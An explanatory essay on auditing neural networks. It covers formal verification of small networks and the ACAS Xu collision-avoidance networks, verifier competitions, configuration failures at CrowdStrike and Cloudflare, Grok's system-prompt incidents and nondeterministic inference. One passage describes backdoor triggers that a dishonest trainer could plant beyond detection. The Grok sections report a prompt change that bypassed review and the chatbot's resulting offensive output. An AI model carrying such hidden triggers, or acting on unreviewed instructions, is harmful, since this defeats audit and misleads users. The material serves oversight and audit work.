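Formal verification can establish what a network does on inputs nobody has tried, because a proof covers a whole range of inputs at once. The proof for the single invoice unit took two lines. A proof for two units takes a little more work and uses the same steps that programs now use on much larger networks.

### A discount of at most $400

Suppose the wholesaler gives a discount of 10 per cent on the part of an order between $2,000 and $6,000. The discount on a $5,000 order is $300, and the maximum discount is $400. A network with two units can calculate this. Its input, x, is the order in thousands of dollars, and its output is the discount in hundreds of dollars. Each unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, as in the radiotherapy networks.

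| Part | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Unit A | x − 2, or 0 if that is negative |
| Unit B | x − 6, or 0 if that is negative |
| Output | A − B |

The claim to prove is that the output is at most 4 for every order from $0 to $10,000.

A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, starts with the range of the input and calculates the range of each unit. If x lies between 0 and 10, the sum in unit A lies between −2 and 8, so A passes on a value between 0 and 8. The sum in unit B lies between −6 and 4, so B passes on a value between 0 and 4. The output can't be higher than the largest A minus the smallest B, which is 8 − 0 = 8, or a discount of $800.

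This bound is too loose to prove the claim, but it doesn't disprove it. A reaches 8 only on an order for $10,000, where B is 4, not 0. The verifier lost this connection by treating the two units separately. To recover it, the verifier splits the problem according to whether B is off or on.

- **B is off.** Then x is at most 6, so A is at most 4 and the output is at most 4.
- **B is on.** Then x is more than 6, so A must be on too, and the output is (x − 2) − (x − 6), which is always 4.

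The claim holds in both cases, which together cover every possible order.

Now suppose training left the weight on unit B slightly too small, so that the output is A − 0.9B. The first case is unchanged, but in the second the output is (x − 2) − 0.9(x − 6), or 0.1x + 3.4, which reaches 4.4 when x is 10. The verifier reports an order for $10,000 as a counterexample, because the network gives it a discount of $440. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once, but a proof cannot be checked so simply.

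### Why the cases can double

Each extra unit doubles the number of on-off combinations, so ten units have 1,024 and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. The discount needed only two cases because unit A was always on when B was. In a larger network, knowing whether one unit is on may determine the states of many others or none.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution.

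Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the conditions can hold together. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit is enough to calculate

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. With 50 conditions, its output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the output always stays below 50 means proving that the puzzle has none. A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.

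Training does not cause this difficulty. Someone could wire the same puzzle on a 407, with three selector contacts in parallel for each condition and an add impulse that must pass through every group in turn. Finding out whether any card can make the counter add would then be just as hard in principle, though a panel has room for only a small puzzle.

The result also concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier.

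### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice as a table of scores for different situations, which took more than two gigabytes. They worried that this was too much for the certified computers on board, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table. Together, the networks take less than three megabytes.

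Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine possible values). A network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

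Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. This is far more cases than any auditor ran through a 407, but the distances and angles vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues wrote ten exact claims about the networks and tried to prove them. Five of the claims are in this table.

| Claim | Networks | Result | Time |
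|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching fast | 42 | True of all | 8 hours |
| A low score for "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far away and much slower | 45 | True of 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in that situation | 36 | True of 1, false of 35 | 23 hours |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after earlier advice of "weak left", in one range with a large difference in height | 1 | False | 11 hours |
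| Never a strong turn if the difference in height is large | 1 | No answer | – |

Reluplex, their verifier, managed this by putting off the splits. It let a unit's values temporarily violate the on-off rule, repaired them afterwards, and split on a unit only after repairing it five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, it could often settle all the others from their bounds. Given up to four hours for each of eight simpler questions, the best of five existing programs answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

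Two of the claims in the table turned out to be false. The third had 35 counterexamples because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the claim. The counterexample to the fourth claim showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The verifier could not have shown whether the claim or the network was at fault, just as Ken Shirriff could not work out from the wires why a counter added 2 or 5.

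Even a true claim applies only within its stated range. The first claim covers an aircraft 1,500 feet ahead, but not one 1,400 feet ahead. None of the ten claims guarantees that the aircraft won't collide, because that also depends on how they move after receiving the advice.

Proving a property over a wider range of inputs takes much longer. Katz and colleagues also proved that the advice stays the same when all five inputs change slightly from a particular starting point. For one starting point, the proof took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 on the network's own scale, and four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

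### What verifiers manage in 2026

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of them did on the same problems. One set covers the ten ACAS Xu claims and has 186 problems, because the first four claims are tested on all 45 networks. Three verifiers solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the claim in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The solved problems include the claim about strong turns on which Reluplex ran out of time.

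Faster hardware and better bounds both helped. The winner, α,β-CROWN, replaces fixed bounds with sloping lines that depend on the input. On the discount network, such a verifier can use the bounds that A is never more than 0.8x and B is never less than 0.8(x − 6). The output is therefore never more than 0.8x − 0.8(x − 6), which is 4.8 whatever x is. The bound on the discount falls from $800 to $480 before the verifier splits anything. The program adjusts the slopes to get the tightest bound it can, then splits if it still has to.

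In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One of these networks, which recognises objects in photographs, has 138 million weights, but some of the claims about it concern changes to a single pixel, which leaves most units little room to switch. Other designs are hard to verify even when they are small. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two transformers, but made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. They have at most 76,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

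Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition classifies 57 per cent of its test images correctly. For 35 per cent of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer stays correct even if every pixel changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. The organisers chose 60 problems from networks of this kind, deliberately including many difficult ones, and the best verifier solved 38.

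Verifiers also make mistakes. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, but eight of the 13 verifiers still gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One had 955 such failures after a last-minute bug invalidated its counterexamples. Two others had 94 and 58, and the winner had one. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another verifier finds a counterexample, so the organisers included problems with known answers. A hundred of these are logic puzzles like the one in the hardness proof, and half of them have solutions.

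Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, and different programs may add the same numbers in a different order. If an output is very close to the limit in the claim, one computer may put it just above and another just below. Reluplex also rounded its calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the rounding did not guarantee a correct result. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules on borderline counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues write that the problem remains. In the longer term they want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

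### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians already use computers to check proofs that are too long for a person to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one minute per line, without stopping, would take 32 years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

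The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains what they had to establish.

The people checking the proof first needed to know that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote the statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Dozens of people then processed the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

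The checker could still have had a bug, so several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the proof again. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. The programs checked an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not run during these checks.

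Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran some of these checks himself. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers.

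People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to it with the help of AI. The second draft has 265 pages and still depends on 13 statements that it does not prove. So mathematicians could be confident that the hypothesis is true before anyone could explain the whole proof.

This is an encouraging precedent for auditors because it means they can sometimes verify a thing without reading it. They still have to read the claim, which is short, and trust the checker. The ACAS Xu networks come fairly close to this. Nobody needs to know what any of their 13,000 weights is for, because the claims are in feet and radians and a verifier checks them, though it is less trustworthy than Lean's. Chatbots are much further from this, and faster verifiers won't help until somebody writes the claim to be checked.

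### Claims that nobody can write down

Nobody has a definition of "helpful" or "honest" as exact as the requirements in payroll or aviation. A payroll department can exactly define a correct total as the sum of each employee's hours times the hourly rate, minus listed deductions. An aviation engineer can state a separation distance in feet.

To prove that a chatbot is honest, a verifier would need a rule that classifies every possible answer to every possible question as honest or dishonest. The rule would have to determine what is true, what the chatbot had reason to think was true, and when a technically correct answer is misleading. A developer could train a second network to serve as the rule. But then the proof would show only that the second network classifies the chatbot's answers as honest, and someone would have to audit that network too.

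Researchers usually prove something narrower. Nobody can define a handwritten 9, but researchers can easily state that an image should count as a 9 if each pixel differs only slightly from those of a particular 9. Most claims about images in the competition are of this kind. They are useful, but they cover only images very close to ones that somebody has already labelled.

One set of problems in the competition applies the same idea to chatbots. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. To comply, the chatbot must first recognise the question, which users can phrase in many ways. Marco Casadio and three colleagues turned this requirement into an exact claim.

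1. Take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and produce variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
2. Use another language model to convert each variant into 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest range for each of the 30 numbers that includes all the variants.
4. Prove that a small network answers "yes, this is the question" for every combination of numbers within those ranges.

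The last step is feasible because the network has only about 4,000 weights and each problem has a limit of 20 seconds. The first three steps are harder. A user may phrase the question in a way that nobody generated, and its numbers may fall outside the ranges. Two sentences with different meanings may also end up with similar numbers. The proof covers only whether the network recognises the question, not what the chatbot then replies. Ladner and colleagues' report suggests that a verified network of this kind could serve as a filter in front of a larger model, which would remain unverified.

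The exact claim is much closer to the real requirement where people already work from written rules, such as the protocol for the radiotherapy networks. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that formal verification needs such rules written as code, and that the computation it requires grows quickly with the size of the network.

Proving that a network meets a complete specification also rules out hidden triggers. If a verifier proves that the discount network gives the correct discount on every order up to $10,000, no order in that range can set off anything else. Proving that it meets a partial specification rules out only the triggers that would violate that specification. Without any specification, an auditor has to search for triggers. But Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant triggers in some kinds of network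 that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the weights.

### Tracing a requirement to a weight

For ordinary software, aviation authorities rely heavily on traceability and don't usually ask for a mathematical proof. Under DO-178C, the standard that authorities in Europe and the United States accept for software on board aircraft, developers break the system's requirements into detailed software requirements. They link each of these to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The links run both ways, so code that serves no requirement stands out.

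Developers of critical software also measure which parts of the code their tests have executed. Suppose a programmer adds a line that leaves item 5793 out of a total. No requirement mentions that item, so tests based on the requirements will probably never execute that line, and the developers then have to explain the line or remove it. An auditor does the same thing less systematically when asking why a wire runs to counter 6D.

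The same procedure finds almost nothing in a neural network. The program that runs the network multiplies, adds and compares with zero, and each of its few instructions serves the requirement to calculate the network's output. One test input executes nearly all of them. If the network leaves out item 5793, the cause is in the weights, which are data to this program. Developers can link the requirement to the whole weight file, but that is no more specific than linking it to the 407's entire panel.

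The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative it calls learning assurance. Developers trace requirements to the training data, training process and tests of the finished model, rather than to individual weights. This would have worked well for the trained invoice unit, because an auditor could have found the gap by comparing the firm's rule with the two training examples.

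EASA's rules for learned components are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA has also drafted a third version of its technical guidance. The earlier version covered AI that assists people or works with them, and the new one adds systems whose human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described this version as "proposed".

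Formal verification could supply some of the evidence that tracing can't. Three of the competition's networks, contributed by the aerospace company Collins, estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Each has between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. Collins can state requirements for the networks' behaviour even though it can't say what each weight is for. Some require the estimate to change only slightly when the sensor readings contain small errors, others require it to move in the right direction when a reading changes, and others require it to lie within a certain range under certain conditions.

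Seven verifiers solved all 62 of these problems, proving 45 of the claims and finding counterexamples to the other 17. A counterexample gives an engineer the sensor readings on which a network violates a claim, but the engineer still has to either work out which weights to change or retrain the network.

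## Does a readable configuration prevent failures?

An auditor who could link every setting to a requirement would still need to know whether the settings suited the machine. Two of the largest computer failures of recent years started with configuration files that engineers could read.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. New kinds of attack appear faster than the company can release new versions of its program, so between releases it sends customers small files of detection rules. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed the Windows computers that received it. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number at over 8.5 million. It took ten days to get about 99 per cent of them back online.

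CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the contents of these files as "configuration data; it is not code". The program stays the same, and the file determines what the program looks for, much as a panel determines what a 407 adds.

The rules in this file concerned named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. Each rule had 21 fields, according to the definition CrowdStrike's engineers used. A field could contain a pattern to match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. But the program supplied only 20 values to compare with these fields. This mismatch had existed since February 2024 and was not detected by any check.

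| Check | Why the rules passed |
|---|---|
| Twelve automated test cases | Every rule had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test | The test rule accepted any value |
| Earlier rules on customers' computers | Every rule had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Validator, on 19 July | It compared the rules with the definition, which had 21 fields |

The program never needed the missing value while field 21 held a wildcard. On 19 July, one of two new rules had a specific pattern in that field, so the program looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read whatever came next in memory, and tried to use it as an address. The address was invalid, and because this part of the program runs inside the core of Windows, the error stopped the whole computer.

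Someone who read the new rule carefully would have found nothing wrong with it, since the definition allowed a pattern in field 21. Only someone who also counted the values in the program could have seen the fault. An auditor of a 407 could have the same problem with a panel that relied on a feature the customer's machine didn't have.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped either, because 12,000 rules with a wildcard in field 21 would have passed just as the 12 did. One test with a non-wildcard pattern in that field would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike now runs such a test for every field.

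The company also put each new version of the program through Microsoft's certification tests, using the latest rule files at the time. So the certificate covered a combination that customers ran only until the next rule file arrived.

### A file that nobody opened

On 18 November 2025, many websites that rely on Cloudflare's network to carry their traffic showed error pages for about three hours, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. The cause was a configuration file for a model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. It normally listed about 60, and the software had room for 200.

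That morning, engineers had changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file retrieved a list of columns without specifying which database they should come from, and after the change it returned duplicates. The file grew past the limit and the software stopped. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200, so its account seems incomplete.

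Anyone who opened the file would probably have noticed the duplicates. But a program built a new version every five minutes and sent it to the entire network, so nobody had a reason to open it. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good files alternated with bad ones. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people. This is the more worrying failure for an auditor, because there was no error message.

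Cloudflare fixed the outage by restoring an earlier copy of the file. It also promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customer input.

### The machinery underneath

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that people who read a program still have to trust whatever runs it. A program called a compiler translates the readable code that programmers write into instructions for the processor. Thompson concluded that reading the original code, however carefully, can't protect anyone from a compiler that has been tampered with. The same applies to the loader, which puts the program into memory, and to the microcode inside the processor. He also warned that tampering gets harder to detect at each lower level.

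The lowest level of a 407 was a cabinet of relays, and McCants could find the ones he wanted in an afternoon. A neural network depends on the program that runs it, libraries of arithmetic routines and the chip, so even an auditor who understood every weight would still be relying on those layers.

One defence is to use several machines that are unlikely to share a fault. The people who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used proof checkers written by different programmers. An auditor can run the same weight file on two separately written programs and compare the results. For the radiotherapy networks, comparing results in two number formats would have exposed the repairs that failed in 16-bit arithmetic. Such comparisons are harder with large language models, because two correct programs often give slightly different answers.

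### Settings around the weights

People choose several settings around a model's weights, and these are a configuration in the same sense as a 407's panel.

| Setting | What it determines |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Written instructions that the model receives before the user's text |
| Sampling settings | How the program picks each token, including how much chance is involved |
| Tool permissions | Whether the model can search the web, run code or make payments |
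| Choice of weight file | Which version of the model answers |

Tool permissions most resemble the 407's wiring. If the software around a model has no connection to a firm's bank, the model can't pay an invoice, regardless of its weights or what anyone types. An auditor can check for that connection without understanding the model.

System prompts are easier to read than a panel because they are in ordinary language. They can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects them on his weblog, found that ChatGPT's study mode, which tutors students instead of giving them answers, consists of custom instructions. In April 2026 he quoted a line from the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that tells the model GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. The line is clear but doesn't include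 the reason for it, which was presumably that the model had been mentioning goblins when they weren't relevant.

A customer may not see all the instructions a model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt. The model gave the right date, so something had supplied it. Another user extracted what looked like a hidden prompt containing the date and a setting for answer length, though Willison could not confirm the wording. A company that had approved its own prompt would have approved only part of what the model received.

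### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI announced that early on 14 May someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

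xAI already had a review process for such changes, but the person had bypassed it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website where anyone can see what changed and when.

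Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published instructions telling it to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Willison first guessed that the new lines were responsible.

xAI gave a different explanation. A code update late on 7 July had added a set of old instructions to what Grok received, and they stayed there for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, which meant that it could pick up extremist views from the users themselves. The company said it had identified these lines by experiment, so even its own staff could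 not tell just by reading a page of plain English which sentences were to blame.

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and it wasn't what Grok was running. Outsiders who studied it were like an auditor who reads one control panel while the machine department runs another.

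xAI's promise in May that nobody could edit the prompt without a review doesn't necessarily cover changes to the code that assembles the prompt. xAI did not say who, if anyone, had reviewed that code.

Publishing the prompts was still useful. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

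This is a proper experiment on a configuration, and people outside the company could run it only because they had the old wording. But the reporters could not have reproduced what happened on 8 July from the published files, because those files didn't contain the instructions that xAI blamed.

### The same sentence in another model

A wire between the same two hubs does the same thing on every 407 that has them. A sentence in a system prompt has no such fixed effect. The network processes it through the weights like any other input, so it is more like an extra card at the front of the deck than a wire.

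To illustrate the difference, suppose the invoice unit has a third input, "be strict", which the firm sets to 1 for every invoice. Training has produced three versions of the unit. All three keep the weights of 1 on the amount and 3 on new suppliers, and the bias of −5, but each has a different weight on "be strict".

| Weight on "be strict" | Limit for established suppliers |
|---|---|
| 2 | $3,000 |
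| 0.5 | $4,500 |
| −1 | $6,000 |

The firm has chosen the same setting, "be strict", each time. The setting has little effect in one version and makes the unit more lenient in another, and nobody could find this out by reading its wording.

A prompt's effect can depend on the model that receives it. When many people blamed Grok's outburst on its prompt, the programmer Ian Bicking objected, in a comment that Willison quotes, that a small change of wording can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the prompt only triggered behaviour that the weights already made possible. An auditor who approved a prompt after testing it with one model would have learned little about its effect on another.

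Even in one model, an instruction can shift answers in opposite directions. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the Times's questions, but FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

The absence of an instruction is also weak evidence that a model will not do something. In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. According to The Decoder, its system prompt contained no instruction to do this. The prompt's instruction was to look for sources representing all sides. Willison explained the searches by suggesting that the model had learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. An unwired card column on the 407 has no effect, but nobody could have ruled out Grok's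 searches by reading its prompt. Removing the search tool would have prevented them.

xAI responded by adding a sentence that told Grok to answer from its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison (2025) could link to the exact change on GitHub. Whether the sentence worked was a question for testing.

### Same weights, different answers

An auditor can compare cryptographic hashes of the we's file to check that the weights haven't changed. A hash works as a fingerprint of the file, and one common kind is 64 characters long, however large the file is. Changing a single weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor can check a prompt or a list of permissions in the same way.

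The hash can change even when the network's decisions don't, for example if someone swaps units P and Q in the invoice network along with their weights. So a matching hash shows that the file is the one somebody tested, but a different hash shows only that the file needs testing again.

Customers who use a model over the internet have no file to check, and providers may replace the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its answers to help customers notice changes, but customers have to trust the company that the fingerprint is accurate.

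A 407 in good order printed the same invoices from the same deck every time, so a difference meant that something was wrong. A language model's output can vary even when the weights file and the prompt stay the same. This can happen even if the operator removes the deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the program always choose the token with the highest score.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 10.0 and five 0.04s. If it adds them to 10.0 one at a time, 10.04 rounds to 10.0 at every step, and the total is 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.2, and the total is 10.2. If that total is one token's score and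 another token scores 10.1, the order of addition determines which token the model writes.

The order can vary because a server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers believed that the order varied because thousands of calculations run in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. The lab showed that this is not the main reason by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and getting exactly the same result each time.

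*Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

That difference is harmless, since Queens is in New York City. A near tie between "pay" and "hold" would matter more. Such variation also affects test results. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work in which a model's accuracy varied by ten percentage points or more when researchers repeated the same test at temperature 0.

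To fix this, the lab rewrote the routines that add numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs with these routines gave 1,000 identical outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown from the lab's routines at 61.5 per cent and reports reducing it to about 34 per cent on average. In one of LMSYS's tests, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal operation and a single output with the new routines.

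LMSYS recommended this mode mainly for finding faults and reproducing results. *LLM-42* (2026) shows why a busy service might avoid it. When one request needed repeatable output, every request in the batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56 per cent. Engineers are working on faster methods. *CoRun* (2026), for example, keeps the fast routines and controls the size of the batches, padding them where necessary.

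*Vosti* (2026) points out that every part of the system has to behave consistently, not just the arithmetic, because the server also decides how to split long prompts and which earlier results to reuse. If the temperature is above 0, someone must also record the seed, the number that starts the random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that the arithmetic can still vary when the seed is fixed.

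Repeatable output is most useful to an auditor after something has gone wrong. Investigators with the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can replay a harmful answer and then change one thing at a time. If the service was running in its normal mode when it gave that answer, the replay may produce a different one, and investigators can't tell whether they have reproduced the original conditions.

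### Old controls that still work

Machine departments could lock control panels in a cupboard without understanding them. Restricting who can change a configuration works the same way for weights, prompts and permissions, as does having one person write a change and another approve it. xAI had an earlier warning in February 2025, when an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). Users found the instruction and xAI removed it.

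Price Waterhouse's advice to keep a copy of the approved wiring and compare it with the machine is easier to follow now than in 1958. A program can compare hashes every minute. It should compare the approved prompt with the text that reaches the model, which would have differed from it on 8 July 2025. Keeping dated copies also helps. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps going back to July 2024, and Willison turned them into a history that lets anyone see which sentences changed from one model to the next.

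Retesting after a change also carries over to AI, but it takes more work. If somebody moved the wire from column 56 on a panel, an auditor could reasonably test just that column and its neighbours on the printout. A change to one sentence of a prompt can affect any answer, so the tester has to repeat the whole set of tests, more than once if the service can give different outputs for the same input.

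In response to its outage, CrowdStrike now sends each new set of rules to a small group of computers and watches what happens before sending it to more. A department with one 407 could not have taken this precaution. Releasing rules in stages limits the damage from faults that no test anticipated, as long as they show up quickly, but a hidden trigger that fires only at item 5793 could pass through every stage.

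A provider can also make a retest necessary even if the customer changes nothing. If the provider replaces the model behind a hospital's approved prompt, the configuration the hospital can read stays the same, but nobody has tested that prompt with the new model.
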